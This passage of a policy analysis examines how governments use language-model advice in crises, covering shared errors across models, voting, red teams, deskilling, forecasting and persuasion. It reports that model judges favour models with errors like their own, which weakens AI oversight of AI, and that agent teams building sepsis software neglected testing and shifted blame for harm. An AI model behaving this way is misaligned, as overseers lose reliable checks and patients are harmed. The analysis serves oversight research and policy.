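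Twenty-three of the programs gave correct results in more than 99.9% of a million tests. But on 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed. The published statistics imply that independent errors would have produced only about 126 such cases. Some programmers shared a misconception, such as forgetting that three points can lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero as well as when it is 180 degrees. Programs from both universities failed on the same tests, so using separate institutions did not prevent shared errors.

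Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not apply to other programs. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described the experiment inaccurately.

Four decades later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the test with programs written by AI (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used 23 models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial screening. On 429 tests, at least two programs failed together, compared with 115 tests expected if their errors were independent.

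Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a vote among three. Most of this improvement came from outvoting a single program that had failed 10,469 times. Voting did little to correct errors that many programs shared, such as calculating the wrong kind of circle. Consulting a second and third model therefore protects well against one unusually bad answer but poorly against a misconception the models share.

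Language models also share errors when they answer questions directly. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

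Goel, Strüber and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a stricter measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions because both are usually right. The measure subtracts this expected agreement and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. The researchers still found that models' mistakes had become more alike as the models improved.

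Hossain and colleagues tested much newer models, asking GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would have. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would cause accurate models to be marked wrong together.

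In the study closest to intelligence work, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) put 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. That figure probably overstates how similarly the models reason, because when an unlikely event happens, every forecaster who gave it a low probability is wrong in the same direction.

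More worryingly, all three models overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If newer models share that tendency, an official who asked three of them whether China would invade by Friday could get three estimates that are too high.

#### Does it help to change developers?

Asking a different developer's model gives more independent advice than asking the same model again. In a test of numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.91 between repeated answers from one model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Asking one model five times can show that its answers are unstable, but it is a poor way to find an error the model makes consistently.

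It is less clear that the developer matters much. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret images, found a correlation of 0.67 within families of related models and 0.53 between families. Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation among leading models from different companies (0.42) as among several versions of Gemini (0.40).

Some pairs of models seem to differ widely. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks, while eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90. However, Spiro found a correlation of 0.74 between older versions of Claude and Gemini, so a pair that is independent on one kind of task may not be on another.

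An agency should therefore choose its second model by measuring how often it shares the first model's errors. The test questions should resemble the agency's work and have known answers, such as questions about intercepts from past exercises. A weaker model may be the best partner, though more useful for raising doubts than for deciding the answer. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But a vote among only GPT, Claude and Grok was still more accurate than the mixed group's, at 93.3% against 91.5%.

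The agency would have to repeat the measurement whenever a developer replaced a model. That could be difficult at the Department of Defense, where, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a 30-day deployment mandate already shortens evaluations.

### Why officials should see the dissent

A majority vote can reject the right answer even when one of the models gives it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. The majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so a shared mistake could easily outvote the correct answer.

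Those figures are a strong argument against averaging, but they do not mean that officials should trust the dissenter, since one of 15 models will sometimes be right by luck. Dissent is useful when it comes with something a person can check. A president can do little with the bare fact that one model disagrees, but if that model's answer cites the brigade's fuel request before the spring exercise, staff know which report to open.

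Sometimes every model is wrong, so there is no correct dissent to report. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that they all failed on the same 5.2% of the mathematics problems. The correlations between pairs of models had predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems, but it suggests that pairwise tests can underestimate the chance that every model fails at once. Crisis questions rarely come with a list of possible answers, and when the models had to write their own answers to graduate-level science questions, they all failed on the same 12.7%.

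Questions of judgment are different, because they may have no correct answer. Jensen and colleagues found that models recommended different actions in the same nuclear scenarios, so consulting several could show a leader that the choice is open. But models can also share a preference that a comparison would not reveal. In an earlier test, CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* found that Claude, GPT and two other models tended to reduce conflict, while Gemini 1.5 and two others tended to escalate. Yet all eight models tested recommended more escalation for the United States, Britain and France than for China. An official who compared only the models' advice for the United States would have noticed that some were more cautious than others, but not this shared tendency.

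### Can models check each other's work?

Having a second model review the first one's answer could save staff time, but the reviewer may be biased. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of other models. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for the accuracy of the answers. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model had done better on the same questions in multiple-choice form.

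Discussion among models is not a reliable remedy either. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single AI agent with a team of nine that divided up the same job. In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

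Teams running Anthropic's Mythos Preview produced software with a detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent's software. Having agents review each other's work, appointing separate reviewers and sending everything to the project manager all failed to close the gap reliably, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished system, and when they noticed harm, they often treated it as someone else's responsibility.

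The most reliable fix combined written safety goals with one agent that was responsible for the whole system's safety and could change any part of it. Every agent in a team ran the same model, so the experiment did not test criticism between models from different developers. It also concerned software and consulting proposals, not intelligence.

Dividing work among several models is like having several offices each write a section of an options paper. A rule on model diversity should therefore name one official who compares the answers, investigates disagreements and can send the paper back. It should also require each model to answer before seeing the others' answers, so that one model's mistake does not spread during the discussion.

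### Buying from several companies is a different safeguard

US policy on multiple models is mostly about purchasing. In NSPM-11, the White House gave the defence secretary and the intelligence agencies until 3 October 2026 to update their procurement so they could quickly adopt advanced models "from multiple vendors". The eight companies that agreed in May to supply the Department of Defense's classified networks include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, SpaceX, Amazon and Reflection, according to PJ Media's *How Much Oversight of AI Does the Government Need* (2026).

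These contracts reduce the risk that a crisis staff loses its only model because a supplier withdraws or the government bans it. prue describes a precedent, the Department of Defense's "second-source" policy of the 1960s to 1980s, which required that at least two factories be able to make each critical electronic component. The policy protected the supply of a chip, but both factories would reproduce any fault in its design.

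An agency could have contracts with eight companies and still put every question about Taiwan to one model. Those companies may also supply fewer than eight different models, since Microsoft and Amazon sell access to other developers' models as well as their own. By removing Claude, the department is giving up one of the two models whose errors were least alike in *Response drift across frontier large language models*.

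Buying from several companies makes it possible to consult a second model on the same question. It could also let agencies that draft papers for the same meeting use different models. NSPM-11 requires neither practice.

Consulting different models therefore remains a proposal, unless a classified rule requires it. The governance policy that NSPM-11 ordered could require staff to consult a second model whenever an AI-assisted claim was a main reason to move forces or threaten an opponent. The second model would need a low measured overlap in errors with the first, and staff would have to report any disagreement between the two. They would also have to check the original source even if the models agreed. In the Chinese ship case, a second model that read the same false report might well have accepted the cargo claim too.

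Running the extra model would take minutes and cost little. It would cost more to keep enough analysts who can settle a disagreement by reading and understanding the intercept themselves.

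## Do human-only red teams and AI-free analysis work, and can they be preserved?

Human challenge groups sometimes improve an assessment, but leaders have often ignored them. It is also hard to keep such a group free of AI, because members who never use a chatbot may still read reports that AI selected, translated or summarised. The best reason to try to keep a group AI-free is that people probably make different mistakes from models. No government appears to have publicly adopted an AI-free channel for crisis advice.

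### Two ways to keep human judgment separate

One design is the human-only red team. In the Taiwan example, three officers who had not seen the AI-assisted summary would read the intercept and older reports on the brigade, write their own explanation, and then look for what the options paper had left out.

Published proposals come close to this design without requiring it. Pfaff's call for dissent, for example, does not exclude AI. *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, proposes combining human and AI analysis to find ways adversaries could exploit US technology policies.

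The other design lets analysts use AI only after they have recorded their own judgment. Researchers call this cognitive forcing, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a 2021 study of it by Buçinca and colleagues. An analyst might read the twelve reports on the brigade, write "60% exercise, 40% landing" with reasons, save the note and only then open the model's summary. If the analyst later changed the estimate, a supervisor could ask which evidence justified the change.

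The evidence for this design is mixed. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations of the AI's answer did, at least in one-off decisions. But three such measures failed in an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially with people who do not enjoy thinking hard about problems. Hurried analysts might also type any number to unlock the tool, so a rule should require reasons as well as an estimate.

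### What challenge groups have achieved

On 4 October 1973, US intelligence agencies reported that a major war between Israel and its Arab neighbours "remains unlikely for the immediate future". Egypt and Syria attacked two days later. Israeli intelligence had made the same mistake and later set up a devil's advocate unit to question its own assessments. The unit is known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite seems likely".

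Fifty years later the unit did its job, but its warnings made little difference. Its head warned four times in the three weeks before 7 October 2023 that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, according to a Channel 12 report cited in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. Two of the warnings went to all senior military and political decision-makers. Junior analysts and border sentries also warned of danger several times, according to IDA, a US defence research institute.

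Israeli intelligence sources told The Jerusalem Post that officials were so sure Hamas was deterred that they dismissed or reinterpreted any evidence to the contrary. The unit apparently had the right to send warnings, but no one had to answer them. Requiring the leader's staff to reply to red teams in writing before the meeting could fix this.

Another problem was that staff passed on single reports from Gaza without context, according to The Cipher Brief. The unit's former head says strategic warning has to draw on all sources. A red team that took one raw intercept to a president would have the same problem.

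#### American attempts

The United States also tried to create a devil's advocate after the 1973 war. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) reports that William Colby, the head of the CIA, wanted an "automatic challenge" to agreed views, and that his staff interviewed senior intelligence managers about how to provide one.

The managers sensibly objected that people assigned to disagree tend to take ever more extreme positions, partly because everyone knows they are playing a role. They also noted that many papers for the National Security Council had very tight deadlines. One official asked what a policymaker should do with an opposing view that the analysts had no reason to think correct.

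In their proposal, finished in November 1974, the staff observed that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any effect. Colby's initiative never produced a permanent office or a compulsory procedure. But even sceptics accepted a challenge where the less likely outcome would be very serious for the United States, and a decision about war meets that condition.

Whoever chooses a red team's members can largely determine what it finds. In a one-off experiment in 1976, the CIA gave the secret evidence on Soviet nuclear forces to Team B, a panel of outside experts known for their pessimistic view of Soviet aims. Team B concluded that the agency had underestimated the threat. Some of its criticism of the CIA's methods was fair, but it also predicted that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the real number.

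CIA director George Tenet created the Red Cell, a permanent group, the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its few analysts challenged assumptions and imagined unlikely scenarios, first about terrorism and later about most regions and subjects. Most of their work is secret, so outsiders cannot judge how often they were right. The Red Cell already existed in October 2002, when US intelligence wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

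Congress then made such challenges a legal duty in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, after the inquiry into the 2001 attacks (Kuperwasser, 2007, *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*). Section 1017 requires the Director of National Intelligence to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies carry out alternative, or "red-team", analysis where appropriate. This duty outlasted the 2024 memorandum, but the law does not mention AI, so an agency could apparently comply by asking a language model for objections.

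Red teams did help leaders in 2007, after US intelligence concluded that a building in the Syrian desert was a nuclear reactor. They looked for another explanation and found none that was plausible, which gave senior officials more confidence in the conclusion, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. International inspectors later agreed that the building was very likely a reactor. However, a red team cannot settle a question about intentions, such as whether Beijing intends to invade, as firmly as a question about a physical fact.

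### Does the challenger have to mean it?

Later experiments gave some support to the managers who called devil's advocacy artificial. Spirituality & Health (2018) describes one in which the psychologist Charlan Nemeth had people discuss how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favoured a low award and learned that two others agreed. In two versions, another member argued for a high award. Participants in one version believed this was the member's real opinion, while those in the other believed the experimenter had assigned it. Nemeth had written the arguments in advance, and they were identical in both versions.

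Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an assigned devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view, while those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered the problem more broadly.

Another experiment put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups whose members really preferred different options searched for evidence in a less one-sided way than groups that relied on a devil's advocate. Neither experiment involved intelligence officers, but both suggest choosing people for a red team who already disagree with the assessment. For example, a China analyst who thinks the brigade is preparing for an exercise should lead the challenge to the Taiwan assessment.

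When nobody disagrees, Nemeth's preferred substitute for dissent is an investment company's practice that she describes in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. After choosing a stock, the company's staff spend several days writing a paper on why the choice is wrong, and then answer questions about it. Crisis staff don't have several days, but in peacetime they could write such papers about their standing war plans.

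The mixed teams that the Stimson Center prefers may have the same problem. A model told to argue the other side is an assigned dissenter, and everyone knows it would have argued the opposite if asked. It may find good arguments, but people might dismiss them, as participants did in Nemeth's experiment. Nobody appears to have tested this with officials.

### Will people keep the skills?

A human-only team needs people who can still translate a broken recording or compare twelve reports without AI. Experienced analysts may lose these skills if they stop practising, and new analysts may never learn them.

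The best-known measurement comes from a 2025 study of clinics where doctors routinely used AI during colonoscopies to find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. When doctors at these clinics worked without AI, their detection rate was 22.4%, compared with 28.4% before they started using it. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the drop as a warning sign, not proof, because a before-and-after comparison alone cannot rule out other causes.

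A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The figures show how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
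| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. However, three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and most of the 13 doctors had used AI for only about 100 each. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the effects of years of dependence on AI. Skill loss among intelligence analysts is plausible but apparently unmeasured. An agency could measure it by having analysts work on old intercepts without AI every year.

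Other institutions have protected old skills by scheduling practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after it noticed an increase in handling errors. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. Neither the airlines nor the Navy gave up the newer technology. An intelligence agency could similarly keep using AI but set aside one working day in twenty for analysis without it.

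Governments can lose the institutions that train red teams as well as the skill itself. About five years ago, the US military closed a programme that trained red teams, according to a graduate's blog post, *On Red Team's Closure*. The graduate supports the closure because the methods took weeks of workshops and made leaders hesitate. He or she argues that models can now produce dozens of challenges in minutes, so the scarce resource is the judgment to pick out the ones that matter. This is a good argument for a shorter process but a weaker one for letting a model write the challenges, because people who read the model's list first may never think of what it omitted.

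### How AI reaches people who don't use it

Suppose the Taiwan red team bans every chatbot from its office. AI could still have shaped almost everything on its desks.

| How AI gets in | What a separate channel would need |
|---|---|
| A model ranks the intercepts, and people open only the top ones | Access to the full collection, including what the model rejected |
| A model translates the message | A linguist who listens to the recording |
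| An AI search tool picks the background reports | A plain search by date, place and unit |
| Other agencies and allies send reports that AI helped to write | The original evidence behind each important claim |
| Colleagues mention what the AI summary concluded | No contact until the team has written its own judgment |
| Staff use a model to shorten the team's paper | A direct route to the decision-maker |

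Labels on AI-written text would help the team spot some of this material, but they would not reveal which intercepts a model had buried.

Linguists could read a random sample of the messages the model rejected, though nobody could read them all. Say a listening post collects 5,000 messages a day and the model passes 100 of them to analysts. If linguists read 200 of the other 4,900 at three minutes each, the work takes ten hours. If the model has wrongly rejected 49 important messages, the sample has an 87% chance of including at least one. If it has wrongly rejected only one, the chance is 4%. Sampling can therefore show that a model misses many important messages, but it probably won't catch an isolated mistake.

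Staffing a complete channel would be expensive. There are 168 hours in a week, so keeping one desk occupied at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five once leave and training are included. Keeping a linguist, an imagery analyst, a China specialist and an editor on duty around the clock would therefore take about 20 people for a single country. An on-call team would need fewer people but might take an hour or two to assemble. Giving more people access to raw intercepts also increases the risk of a leak.

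Completely separating analysis from AI is probably impossible, because software processes satellite images and radar signals before anyone sees them, and some of that software uses machine learning. A narrower, practical rule would keep language models out of every step between the original recording or image and the decision-maker.

Most governments would do better to start with one linguist and one analyst, who would check claims against the original source only when those claims could lead to the use or threat of force. This check would not find a missing option or a buried intercept, so the agency would still need a red team and the random sample.

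### Are unaided people now worse analysts?

The most serious objection to preserving human-only red teams and AI-free analysis is that AI may be better at the work. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters in July 2026.

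Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. The institute acknowledges this weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by giving professionals and AI systems the same questions in the same season. In the second quarter of 2025, its team of ten professionals beat the best AI systems by an average of 20.03 points per question. Metaculus reported a gap of 1.25 points for spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gave a gap of 0.26 for summer. Neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. In September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*,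 2026).

On standard forecasting questions, the best AI systems match the best people. Most analysts are not superforecasters, so an ordinary analyst working alone would probably do worse than a good AI system. Adding a person to an accurate model does not guarantee a better answer. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76% on diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

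When someone checks a model's answers, it matters more that their errors differ from the model's than that they make fewer, because a person who is wrong more often can still catch a mistake that a second model would share. However, this person will also dispute many correct answers, and someone has to settle each dispute. The red team should therefore be able to make staff re-examine the evidence, but its estimate should not automatically replace the model's.

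There is some evidence that people contribute information that language models don't. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measured how much information forecasts added to prediction market odds. Language models added almost nothing, while superforecasters added at least ten times as much. This evidence is weak because the paper is self-published and had only one round of human forecasts available.

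People and models also behaved differently in the National Security Institute's Taiwan game. The team playing China attacked the islands of Kinmen and Matsu when it faced a US National Security Council run by AI, but backed down against one run by people. The institute suggests that the AI had signalled too clearly that its aim was to avoid a confrontation. One game cannot show which council would usually do better, but a president who heard from both would at least have known that they disagreed.

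People and models can still make the same mistakes, because models learn from what people write, including decades of confident analysis. Human analysts can also share mistakes with each other, as analysts in two countries did in 1973. An agency should therefore test whether a human team's errors overlap with the model's, as it would for a second model.

Forecasting tournaments also leave out much of what a crisis staff does. The organisers write the questions, while a staff has to work out which questions to ask. Leaders often need conditional forecasts, such as whether China would land troops if the United States sent a naval escort. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the abilities researchers still need to test in AI. A human-only team may therefore be more useful for finding a missing question or option than for better estimating how likely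 an invasion is.

### What governments have adopted

The nearest public equivalents to human-only red teams are Israel's devil's advocate unit and the US requirement to carry out alternative analysis. Neither is known to require people to work without AI. A secret rule could exist. Some analysts surely still work without AI out of habit, but habit is a poor safeguard when agencies are pressing staff to use AI tools.

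Having analysts record a judgment before opening the model's answer would be much easier to introduce than a red team on duty around the clock. An agency head could order the first, and it would add a few minutes to each report. The red team needs a budget for 20 people, who must be trained before the crisis begins.

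## Can leaders be trained to use model advice well?

Training probably helps people reject wrong AI advice, but the evidence comes from cadets and survey participants. Nobody appears to have tested such training on ministers or presidents. In the best military comparison, West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of about the same age, though their training may not be the reason. The US government has ordered an AI curriculum for national security staff, but a president can't be required to take it.

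### What a leader would need to know

Leaders can use a model sensibly without knowing how it works, as long as they know how its answers go wrong. One basic lesson is that a model often states a guess as confidently as a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with factual questions from fields such as law, health and business. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the guessing rate, which the firm calls the hallucination rate, as the share of wrong answers among questions a model failed to answer correctly. The rest are partial answers and refusals.

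Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported November 2026 guessing rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at a high effort setting. The lowest rate in December was 4%, for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

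A rate of 59% means that a model guesses on 59% of the questions it can't answer, not that 59% of its answers are wrong. Suppose staff put 100 questions about Chinese military logistics to two models. Model A knows more but has a rate of 59%, while Model B has a rate of only 4%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 18 | 2 |
| Refusals | 12 | 38 |
| Share of its answers that are right | 80% | 97% |

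An analyst who checks everything might prefer Model A, but a president with no time to check would be safer with Model B. The real test measures recall, so a model that summarises reports it has been given may guess less often than these rates suggest.

Leaders should also ask who produced a figure. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed its own hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on launch day. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model that month. The two organizations must have used different questions or definitions, and a minister who saw only one of their figures would have a poor idea of the risk.

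Such figures go out of date within months. The rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, then rose for GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two Astra figures are not strictly comparable because Artificial Analysis removed some easy questions in October. A new model can also be worse than the old one in a way that matters for briefings. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software, where it was more likely to leave out key facts.

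A short demonstration could teach leaders that a model's answers shift with the wording of the question. An instructor would ask a model "Why are they about to land?", then "Why might this be an exercise?", and then repeat the first question word for word. Tests by Jensen and colleagues suggest that the model might answer the repeated question differently.

### Persuasive answers need not be accurate

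A model can also be wrong and convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The AI moved their views 4.6 percentage points further than debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

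The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After eight hours of this, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, which cut the checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

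The total number of claims a persuader made was a better predictor of how far people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. People also could not tell when an AI or human persuader was making things up. Their suspicion that the persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05). AI's lead over human persuaders was only slightly smaller among people who knew the issue well (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

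An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that where extra training or different prompts made a model more persuasive, they also made it less accurate. The study tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims.

The researchers in the 2026 study told the models to persuade participants, which an agency would not normally do with a briefing tool. But an official who asks for "the strongest case for a naval escort" gives much the same instruction. The participants were also members of the public who chatted with the models alone, while a president has advisers who can object.

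The AI's effect on people's views fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That decline is reassuring for elections, but a leader in a crisis may decide within the hour, before the effect fades.

These results suggest that the tool's design may protect leaders better than a warning about persuasion would. An agency could limit an AI adviser to a few claims per answer, each with its source. But under a strict word limit, the model in the Taiwan example might leave out the spring exercise, so the agency should reserve one claim for the best evidence against the model's conclusion.

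### Do people who know more about AI rely on it better?

The largest experiment in a national security setting suggests that a little knowledge of AI can increase reliance on its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

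Participants with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to beginners' overconfidence, since people who have learned a little about AI may know what it can do but not where it fails.

If training changes people's reliance on AI in the same way that reliance varied between people in the study, a one-hour briefing could make a minister more dependent on AI than no briefing at all. The study can't show whether this happens, because it compared different people and did not follow anyone through training. Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, because the AI's advice was sometimes right.

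*What is Human in Judgment?*, a follow-up study by Horowitz, Kahn and a colleague at West Point, examined responses to good and bad advice separately. It gave the same task to 236 cadets in 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and civilians 18%. Across all the easier rounds, including those where the AI was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and civilians in 9.0%.

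West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". The researchers think this teaching helped but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians, and people who are good at a task have less reason to change their answers. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they could not adjust for everything that distinguishes people who choose an army career.

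Cadets also held more balanced opinions than civilians. They were more likely both to see benefits in AI and to worry about its dangers. Overall, they rejected the idea that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians accepted it.

#### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Training that makes people suspicious of everything would also do harm. In 1988 the combat system of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship, correctly identified an approaching aircraft as an Iranian airliner. The crew, under extreme stress, overrode the system and shot the airliner down.

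*What is Human in Judgment?* reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of rounds. Those figures are probably far too high, because they seem to count everyone who kept their first answer when the AI was right, including people whose first answer was already correct. The number of rounds in the comparison supports this reading, since it nearly equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The study therefore doesn't show whether the cadets' caution made them miss useful help.

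Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Civilians barely distinguished between the two. The researchers see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but they had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate. The cadets had rightly learned to care about testing, but an unsupported assurance would have been enough to sway them. A leader should therefore ask what the tests covered and how often the model failed.

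#### Explanations, practice and deciding first

Explanations of a model's advice can help or harm. In a 2025 review cited by the West Point researchers, Romeo and Conti found that the best designs made users check the AI's output independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. A briefing tool that adds a neat paragraph of reasons under each recommendation could therefore lead leaders to trust it when they shouldn't.

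Experience with a good tool can make people less careful. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. As models improve, leaders will see fewer mistakes in daily use, so they may need deliberate practice at spotting them.

Participants in both aircraft experiments gave their own answer before they saw any advice, and many still switched to a wrong one. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so neither measures how much deciding first helps. Direct tests of deciding first have given mixed results.

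None of this closely resembles a conversation with a language model. The adviser in the aircraft experiments named an answer without arguing for it. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, 50 specialists usually adopted the option their AI agent favoured, despite their expertise. No comparable trial with senior officials appears to have been published.

### What an exercise for leaders could test

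An agency could base a two-hour training session on the Taiwan example. Officials would read a model's briefing that was correct except that it gave an invented port of departure and left out the spring exercise. They could question the model, call an analyst or ask for the original intercept before recommending what to do.

The instructor would have to count both the false claims officials accepted and the correct claims they rejected. If five of the model's ten claims were false, an official who rejected all ten would catch every error but also throw away five correct claims. The missing spring exercise would need a separate score, because the aircraft experiments could not measure how people deal with omissions.

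Such an exercise could also provide the missing evidence. If an agency had 60 officials to train, it could draw lots to pick 30 to take the course first, then give all 60 the same test before the other 30 take it. Comparing the two groups' scores would show whether the course worked. Repeating the test six months later with a new model would show whether the lessons lasted.

### Who has to attend

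It is unclear whether officials met the 3 October deadline for the AI for National Security Curriculum that NSPM-11 ordered. The White House wants the course to teach staff to use AI "in accordance with applicable guidance", which will be difficult until the new governance policy is issued.

NSPM-11 does not define the "relevant personnel" the curriculum is for, so the officials who design the course could include the president's briefers or limit it to people who use AI every day. People who read AI output but never open a chatbot can also be persuaded by it or miss what it leaves out. The nonbinding US-led declaration on military AI is clearer about whom states should train, covering people who "use or approve the use" of AI. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024.

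There is no public sign that a president or minister has practised with a language model in an exercise. Cadets must attend classes, and an agency can require analysts to take a course before they get access to a tool, but presidents and ministers have nobody above them who can require training. Many also take office with no background in intelligence or AI. Some will also assume that their advisers have already dealt with the problem.

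Training the advisers is the next best option. The president's briefer could bring the original source for any claim that might lead to the use of force, and point out where the model's answer changed with the wording of the question. That would help even a president with no training, but only if the office's procedures supported it. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents with Patriot air defence missiles in 2003, which together killed three people. Faulty automated identification contributed to both, but so did an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

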